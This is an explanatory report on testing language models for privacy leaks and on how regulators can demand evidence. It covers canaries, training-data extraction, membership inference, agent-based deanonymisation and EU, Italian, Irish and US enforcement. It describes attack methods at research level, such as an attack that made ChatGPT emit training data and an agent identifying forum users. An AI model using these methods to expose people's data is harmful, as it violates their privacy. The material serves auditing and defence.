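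A passage that appears often may also be simple, so this kind of study can't fully separate the effects of repetition and simplicity on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly inserting made-up biographies into the training data, each between 0 and 256 times. They trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models memorised less when trained on the larger dataset, and larger models memorised text after fewer copies. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset could identify a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy if the attacker supplied the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower if the attacker knew only the person's name.

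When the text appeared in training also mattered. Smaller models no longer reproduced text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but text from the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. This is another reason to worry about fine-tuning on users' chats, since it happens last.

Mireshghallah and Li saw no significant risk for text that appears fewer than four times in the training data, but that threshold depends on the test. Wei and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia passages and could detect those that appeared four times, while a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until passages appeared 16 times. Accuracy on some benchmark questions rose after the model had seen them once.

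### Planted records

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a test in which a developer adds artificial records, called canaries, to the training data to see whether the model memorises them. The reviewer knows exactly what to look for, and a leak harms nobody because the records are invented.

In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022), for example, researchers planted ten sentences that each contained a random six-digit ID number. They repeated each sentence 20 times. After training, they ranked all one million possible numbers by how probable the model considered them and calculated the canary's exposure:

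Exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that ranks first among a million has an exposure of 19.93. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 10, which is strong evidence of partial memorisation even though the model would be unlikely to output the number. A canary that the model has not memorised at all would typically rank around the middle, with an exposure of about 1.

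The result depends heavily on the type of canary. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from the Enron corporation. They planted 3,000 canaries of each type and kept 3,000 similar ones out of the training data for comparison. Some canaries were random tokens, some were real emails and some were templates filled with fake personal details. Others were written by a version of Gemma, on a setting that made its word choices unusual. These generated canaries were easier to detect than the other types, probably because they were odd enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary language for the model to learn. In some tests of models with formal privacy protection, only the generated canaries showed a significant leak, so a reviewer who used only the older types would have missed it.

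Some companies keep a fine-tuned model private and release only text that it generates. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether this is safe by training a second model on 100,000 generated emails. They could still detect many of the canaries planted in the original training data and reconstruct parts of some, although keeping the first model private gave considerable protection. Their main tests repeated each canary ten times, and canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, so a typical customer's email would probably be less exposed.

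### Extraction rates

Reviewers use extraction tests to look for training text in a model's output. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), an early study by Carlini and others, recovered usernames, phone numbers and other personal details from GPT-2. The researchers had to identify memorised examples by hand, and found only about 600 in a 40-gigabyte dataset. When Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted a later open model, GPT-J, with its own training text, they could extract at least 1% of the dataset.

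Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted gigabytes of text from several models without knowing in advance what was in the training data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like an assistant, which made it seem safer by hiding the text it had memorised without removing it. An attack that disrupted this behaviour made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as it normally did.

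An extraction rate is the percentage of tested passages that a model reproduces. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured this rate for 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile, a public training dataset. They gave models from the open Pythia family up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, including almost 20% of email addresses but less than 5% of phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

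Some of these successes may have been guesses, since an email address is often easy to predict from a name in the preceding text. A comparison with a model that had never seen the Pile, like the one Carlini, Lee and colleagues made with GPT-2, would have helped to show whether they were. The test also assumes that an attacker has the original document. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, which this test measures, from associative memorisation, where someone can recover a detail from a related fact such as its owner's name. Tests of associative memorisation are closer to what a stranger without the document could do.

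An extraction rate can also be too low. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests use a single query or only the model's most probable answer, while real users can ask repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then:

Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A personal detail that a model reveals once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly not appear in a single attempt, but someone who tried 2,300 times would have a 90% chance of getting it. Reviewers should therefore report how many attempts they made.

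### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. A record's presence there can be sensitive even if nobody can extract the record. If a developer fine-tuned a model on notes from an HIV clinic, proof that someone's notes were included would reveal that the person was a patient.

The simplest tests measure how well the model predicts the record, because, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains, models tend to predict text better if they have seen it in training. Reviewers describe a test's accuracy with two rates:

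True positive rate = members the test identifies ÷ all members

False positive rate = non-members the test wrongly flags ÷ all non-members

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have records in the training data, and can choose between two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Members identified | 500 | 100 |
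| Non-members wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 5% | 50% |

Test A finds five times as many members as Test B, but nearly everyone it flags is a non-member, so being flagged by Test B is more dangerous. Researchers often summarise a test with its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even when the AUC is only slightly above 0.5, an attacker may be able to identify a small group of members with confidence, so reviewers should also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

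The largest study of this kind is *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Most attacks used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data, to learn how a model behaves on records that were in its training data and on records that weren't. This takes far more computation than most attackers could manage. Still, when the researchers trained models in the usual way, with a single pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. More passes increased the risk. One model's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

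Of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. But even the easiest of these to extract would have required about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or odds of roughly 1 in 100,000 per attempt. A model can therefore reveal that a record was in its training data without being likely to reproduce it, so an extraction test that finds nothing doesn't rule out a membership leak.

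Many earlier studies reported better results because their members and non-members were different kinds of text. They often took members from before a model's training cutoff date and non-members from after it. Software can use the dates and topics mentioned in the texts to tell the two groups apart, without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found this kind of flaw in eight test datasets, and *SoK* (2024), by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, found it in all six it checked. The problem has persisted in newer benchmarks, and *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between the two groups in most of those it examined.

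*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can estimate the false positive rate of a membership inference test without a proper sample of comparable text that the model has not seen. This limits what an author can prove by testing their own article.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) found a way to create a comparison sample for some datasets in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. Web pages and computer code often contain random strings, such as shortened links. A reviewer can generate new strings by the same rule and test whether the model treats the originals differently. Using 100 original strings from each dataset, the researchers identified every training dataset they tested for four open models and did not wrongly flag any others. The test shows that a developer used a dataset, but not that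 the model leaks any particular person's record.

### Inferring facts from a user's writing

To test whether a model can infer personal facts from text, reviewers need no training data, only writing samples from people whose age, location or occupation they know. They remove direct statements of those facts, ask the model to infer them and compare its answers with the truth. They should also compare the results with a simple guess, such as naming the most common location every time.

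*Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that models could infer location, age and other traits from small cues in online posts, often even after anonymisation software had processed the text. *Beyond PII* (2025) explains that such software can remove a city's name but is much less effective against a mention of a local landmark. Reviewers should also distinguish a chatbot's memory (what it has stored) from its inferences (what it concludes), as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) does. If a user deletes a stored conclusion, the chatbot may reach it again from other messages.

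Models can even infer who someone is. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and cost $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who had. But the agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

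### Searching the training data

Reviewers can also search the training data. Subramani and colleagues wrote software to find personal details in the Pile and estimated that it contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 278,000 US phone numbers in the usual format. The software had flagged nearly 1.3 million items as phone numbers, but checks by hand suggested that almost four in five were not. Searches for fixed patterns also miss details that have no standard format, such as a description of someone's illness.

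Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. They found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that it included at least 136,000 images of résumés. The dataset's creators had used software to blur faces, but the software missed at least 100 million faces.

A model won't necessarily reveal a personal detail in its training data. However, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that personal details were easier to extract from models trained on more of them. Searching the training data for these details is most useful before training, when the developer can still remove them.

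### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one person, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is the training procedure, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, whichever of the two datasets includes the person:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

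If epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) are both zero, the person's data make no difference to the result. If ε is 2 and δ is zero, no result can be more than 7.4 times as likely with the person's data as without them. Delta allows a small probability that this limit fails. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and by adding random noise to every update. This makes the model less accurate, and some groups may lose more accuracy than others.

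*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google built using this method throughout pretraining. The model has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google tested it on about one million passages from its training data and detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. But VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. Google says the model is comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

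VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If five sequences contain facts about the same person, the guarantee for that person could weaken to an ε of 10, which would allow some results to be about 22,000 times as likely as they would be without those sequences in the training data. Reviewers should therefore check whether a guarantee covers each sequence, each person or some other unit.

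### Auditing a privacy guarantee

A mistake in the code can break a guarantee that is correct on paper, so reviewers test it with membership inference. In the definition above, let S be all the results in which the test flags a record as a member. The probability of S is the true positive rate if the record was in the data and the false positive rate if it was not. Therefore:

True positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

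ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate]

If δ is zero and a test detects 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, so a developer that claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong. The formula also shows why low false positive rates matter. If the training records had been chosen at random, test A in the earlier table would show that ε is at least 1.6, and test B that it is at least 4.6.

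These figures assume that the reviewer knows the rates exactly. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) therefore uses a cautious low estimate of the true positive rate and a cautious high estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose a reviewer trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the test flags the canary in 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. The lower bound on ε would be 2.3 if those rates were exact, but at 95% confidence it is about 1.5, which is too low to disprove a claim that ε is 2.

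Training a large model 2,000 times would be too expensive. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a newer approach that plants many independent canaries in a single training run. Rossi and colleagues use random strings already in the data instead of planting canaries, but they tested this kind of audit only on small fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion parameters.

An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm one. If the best attack shows only that ε is at least 0.5, the true value might be 2 or 20.

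### What a clean result proves

A failed attack shows only that one method failed under certain conditions. ChatGPT seemed to reveal little training data until researchers found a better attack. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with chats they planted in the *Hubble* models. A model did little better than chance when they gave it a username and asked it to choose the matching personality description from ten options, but it was right up to 34% of the time when they gave it the description and asked for the username.

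Even a very large test can miss memorised passages. If a reviewer finds none in a random sample of one million, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, at 95% confidence. VaultGemma's dataset contains about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so up to about 38,000 memorised sequences could remain undetected. The mathematical guarantee is therefore better evidence of VaultGemma's safety than Google's extraction test, provided Google implemented the guarantee correctly.

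Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private. A good result is more convincing if the reviewer also shows that the attack can find a leak, for example by detecting canaries that the developer repeated often enough for the model to memorise. Vohra and Ravikiran applied the same idea by planting disparities in their bias test. Whether a good result is enough for a model to count as anonymous is a separate legal question.

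### Which tests can outsiders run?

Most of the precise results above come from small or open models because their training data are public, which is rarely true of the leading models.

| Test | What a full test requires | What an outsider can do without the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Planted records | Adding canaries before training | Plant invented records through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one |
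| Extraction | Passages from the training data | Prompt the model and look for matching text online |
| Membership inference | Known members, comparable non-members and usually the model's probabilities | Test a dataset they own, if it contains enough random strings and the developer reveals probabilities |
| Trait inference | Writing by people whose traits are known | Run the full test |
| Data search | The training data | Search public datasets that the developer may have used |
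| Audit of differential privacy | Canaries or random strings known to be in the data | Check which unit the published guarantee protects |

Carlini, Lee and colleagues concluded that a proper audit of memorisation probably requires prompting a model with its training data. An outsider without that data can still prove that a leak exists. If a chatbot gives out someone's private phone number, the outsider should turn off web search and ask again, since the chatbot may have looked the number up. If it produces the correct number again, memorisation is a likely explanation. But an outsider who asks for 1,000 people's numbers and gets none can't calculate an extraction rate, because they can't tell how many of those numbers were in the training data.

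## What can privacy regulators make a developer show?

Outsiders seldom have the training data they need for a full privacy test, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets privacy regulators order a developer to hand it over. The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable living person, including what people post in public. It is less useful for detecting bias. It requires companies to process data fairly, which rules out unlawful discrimination, but it does not set a test for how a model treats different groups.

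### What a developer must do before training

A developer needs a legal basis for training on personal data. It could ask for consent, but it can't ask everyone whose name appears in a copy of the web, so developers often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how this applies to AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must do three things:

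1. Identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, such as building a chatbot to assist users.
2. Show that it needs the personal data and that no less intrusive method would work.
3. Show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

The third step depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone may not know that an old forum post is still online, and a sentence in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean that users expect their data to train a model. A developer can strengthen its case with safeguards beyond those the law already requires, such as replacing real names with invented ones or delaying training after data collection so that people have time to object.

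If training is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the developer must also complete a data protection impact assessment before training starts. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the assessment to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the developer has a data protection officer, an internal adviser whom it may not dismiss for doing the job, it must consult that officer. It must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which gives developers plenty of room to skip this step.

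The company does not normally have to send the assessment to anyone. Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before processing the data only if the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the company's safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks, or up to 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can also prohibit the processing. But a company that considers its own safeguards sufficient does not have to consult the regulator. New York's bias audit law has a similar weakness, because employers there decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

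A regulator can, on its own initiative, demand documents, carry out audits, enter premises and obtain access to personal data and equipment. It can also halt processing temporarily or permanently. The maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to carry out a required impact assessment is half that.

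### When does a model count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer would have fewer obligations if its model counted as anonymous. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. National regulators had no common position at the time.

The EDPB answered in December 2024 that it does not. A model's weights don't look like records about people, but they may still contain information that someone can extract. Regulators must therefore decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

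- the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the probability that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

The regulator must consider every method that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

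A model with a low average extraction rate can still fail this demanding standard if it reveals a few people's phone numbers. A filter that blocks personal details in a chatbot's answers can reduce the probability of obtaining them through queries, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights from extracting them. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It gives no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" probability, so two regulators could disagree about the same test results.

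The EDPB says that a regulator should ideally check whether the developer's records include:

- any impact assessment, or the reasons for deciding that none was necessary
- the data protection officer's advice
- the source of each training dataset and the measures taken to protect people in it
- evidence of the model's theoretical resistance to attacks, including the ratio of training data to parameters
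- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- what the developer told deployers about the remaining risks

If these records do not show that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Unlike an outside researcher, who has to find a leak to prove there is a problem, a regulator can act because the developer lacks convincing evidence that the model is safe.

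If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the regulator can fine it or order it to delete part or all of the dataset, or even the model. A company that deploys someone else's model also has to make checks. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model should look at where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach.

As an exception, the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models, but it may also let them keep the commercial benefit of unlawful training.

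### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to use these powers on ChatGPT. On March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach at the service, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on April 11, after OpenAI supplied information and offered to cooperate, but ordered the company to take several measures, including a campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT used personal data. According to ThePrint, the service returned after OpenAI dealt with issues including users' right to refuse the use of their data for training.

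The Garante continued its investigation and decided on a €15 million fine in November 2024. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment in OpenAI's appeal, lists the Garante's grounds:

- OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante.
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training.
- Its privacy policy did not give people enough information.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
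- It had not carried out the media campaign as ordered.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

In March 2026, the Rome court annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. But Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally began proceedings. The court ruled that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

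The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only its files on continuing violations. The judge rejected this distinction, under which regulators would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before they knew which of them had jurisdiction, and several might end up handling parts of the same case.

The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or had informed people properly, and those questions remained unanswered three years after the ban. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The lasting result of the case was the changes OpenAI made in 2023 to restore its service.

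### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for much of the industry. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. Most of this work is voluntary consultation before a product launches. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, counts 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, on AI and other matters. The companies started 43% of them.

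Early consultation can lead a developer to pause its plans, as Meta's case shows. In March 2024, the company told the DPC that it planned to train a language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*, users originally had until June 26 to opt out. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan that June. The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models, partly so that the same rules would apply across Europe.

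Meta submitted a revised plan after the EDPB replied. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes. Meta gave users longer notice, made its objection form easier to use and kept it open for more than a year. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output, and revised its impact assessment and legitimate interest assessment. The DPC required a further report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards worked, but did not promise to publish it.

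Meta planned to begin training on May 27, 2025, nearly a year after the pause. It still did not need users' consent, and anyone who overlooked the notices would have their public posts included. People without accounts were in a weaker position, since users may have named them in posts but the notices appeared inside Facebook and Instagram. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a think tank's commentary, interpreted the DPC's statement as implying that the DPC did not object to the plan. The Hamburg regulator was less satisfied and opened a hearing with Meta.

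X was less willing to wait. It gave the DPC its impact assessment and legitimate interest assessment while developing Grok, but these did not resolve the regulator's concerns. In 2024 the DPC went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* notes that this was the first time the DPC had used its power to seek an injunction. The case ended when X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1 of that year.

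The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent. It appears not to have reached a decision by December 2026. In February 2026, the DPC opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images that people had made with Grok.

More recent disputes concern agents, which can read a user's email and messages. These contain information about other people, who may not know an agent is involved. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a Politico report from November, says that X had trained models on information its agent had gathered about third parties. X suspended this training after the DPC asked it to.

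On December 4, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It also got several companies to commit to not training on especially sensitive data, such as health information. It did not name the companies, so their users can't check whether they are keeping their word.

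### California's risk assessments and security audits

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to assess certain uses of personal information before they begin. These uses include selling the information, processing sensitive information, using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring or lending, and training that technology on personal information. Training a general chatbot does not automatically require an assessment, but a developer could need one if it lets customers use the model for such decisions.

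The business must weigh the benefits of the activity against the risks to people's privacy. It can include unlawful discrimination among the harms, so an assessment may cover bias, but the business doesn't have to test for bias. For activities that began before 2026 and are still going on, the assessment is due by the end of 2027.

Businesses must start sending the California Privacy Protection Agency basic information about their assessments by April 2028, such as how many they completed and what types of data were involved. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full assessment, which the business must provide within 30 days. The public has no similar right to see it.

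Larger businesses that handle a lot of personal information must also have an annual cybersecurity audit. The first reports are due in April 2028 for those with annual revenue above $100 million, and one or two years later for smaller ones. The auditor can be an employee, as long as they are independent of the security team. The audit examines protections such as encryption and access controls. It could reveal that too many employees can read stored conversations, but it doesn't have to test whether a model has memorised them.

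### The US Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

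The inquiry is mainly about safety, and bias is not among the reported topics. The inquiry could still matter for privacy if internal documents show that a company used conversations in ways its policy did not disclose. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the companies' answers go to the agency rather than the public. But an FTC case can have lasting effects. An older order, for example, required Facebook to undergo regular outside privacy assessments. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

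### The EU's proposed changes

The EU may soon make it easier to justify training on personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules has been law since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments have not passed.

The EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a new Article 88bis would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. The member states also want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

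The privacy campaign group noyb strongly opposes the new article. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically put a company's interest in AI above people's rights, even for data they entered decades ago. The member states added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to comply with the law, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

The disagreement is about whether a developer would still have to weigh its interests against other people's. If it would, the article mostly confirms current practice. If it would not, as noyb argues, regulators would lose one of their best reasons for demanding changes before training, since Meta's revised plan depended on that weighing. Impact assessments and the rules on informing people would remain.

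None of this is final. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the groups in the European Parliament were still far from agreement. Cornelißen expects the Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and it must then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. In the meantime, the existing GDPR applies.

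### Do regulators arrive too late?

Critics argue that regulators usually act after a developer has trained its model. The Italian case supports them. The Garante blocked ChatGPT four months after its public release and decided on the fine nearly two years after the release. The Cross-Border Data Forum sums up Europe's record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", but this seems to leave out the €5 million fine that Italy imposed in 2025 on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot.

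Delay also makes a breach harder to correct. An objection form is much less useful once a model has learned from someone's posts, because developers cannot easily remove one person's data from the weights. The EDPB allows regulators to order a model's deletion, but tells them to consider whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. The more a developer has spent on a model, the easier it is to argue that deleting it would be disproportionate.

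But the Irish cases show that regulators can act in time. Meta had to wait almost a year, and several companies gave up plans to train on private messages. Early action seems to depend on the regulator learning of a plan in advance. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the commission's supervision as voluntary, and the GDPR requires prior consultation only when a company concludes that its own safeguards are inadequate. A developer can therefore often avoid early scrutiny, at the risk of a later investigation.

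Regulators have far more power than any hired auditor. They can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to withhold and order it to stop unlawful training, while an auditor who finds such training can tell the client and perhaps resign. Voluntary consultation also works better because both sides know the regulator has these powers. X's agreement in 2024 came only after the DPC had gone to court.

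A regulator can have these powers without using them to examine a model. The DPC says it assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other documents, and its public account of the Meta case mostly covers notices, objection forms and filters. A hired tester who can search the training data and run extraction attacks may learn more about what a model has memorised. Regulators could also use their audit powers to obtain the data and weights, and employ specialists to run these tests before release.

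## When do bias testing and privacy protection conflict?

Testing for bias on real users requires knowing who belongs to which group, but privacy law and good practice discourage companies from collecting that information. A regulator that obtains a developer's records may therefore be unable to tell whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, because the company may never have recorded anyone's ethnicity. Some privacy protections can also make a model work less well for small groups.

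### Missing data about groups

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) reports interviews with 38 people who work on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and check for discrimination. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank that knows loan applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity.

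By default, the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Consent is one exception, but *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) points out that job seekers may not feel free to refuse an employer. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European company can usually test for sex bias more easily than for racial bias.

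### Why small groups need large samples

Suppose a reviewer picks 1,000 users at random, and 2% of them belong to a minority. That leaves 20 people. If half of them get a good result from the model, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22

If a sample of 1,000 users includes 20 members of a minority, and the measured rate for those 20 is 50%, the true rate for the minority could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. For the other 980 users, the margin would be about 3 points. If the model treated the minority 15 points worse, the reviewer often couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. Reducing the minority's margin to 5 points would take about 385 members, and therefore a sample of more than 19,000 users.

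A larger sample gives the company sensitive facts about more people, which conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that it should hold no more personal data than it needs. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. It found that minimising or anonymising individual records could greatly increase the auditor's error, even when the auditor was only estimating simple gaps between groups.

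Publishing totals instead of individual records can still reveal a person's result. If a report says that a tool rejected all three Native American women who applied, anyone who knows one of them learns her result. A company can hide individuals by adding random noise to each count. A common method for differential privacy adds an average error of 1/ε people, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, the average error is two people, which changes the rate for a group of 20 by 10 percentage points but the rate for a group of 980 by about 0.2. If ε is 0.05, the average error is 20 people, as large as the entire smaller group.

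He et al. cite Zaccour et al.'s finding that such statistics were reliable with 1,000 people at an ε of about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 at 0.05. Zaccour et al. also cite work that found an audit can still be reliable despite the noise if the sample is larger and includes equal numbers from each group. However, the auditor has to know who belongs to the minority to draw an equal sample.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

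The AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to developers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a summary published by the Austrian Parliament. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies responded in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" standard.

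The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on July 27, 2026. It replaced the old permission, in Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a that also covers deployers of high-risk systems and companies that develop or deploy other AI. The developer of a general-purpose language model can therefore use it. A company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
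- Technical limits on reuse and up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

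A paired test with invented applicants doesn't use anyone's real ethnicity data, so a company that wants to use such data would have to explain why the test isn't enough. It could reasonably answer that only real records show who got an interview.

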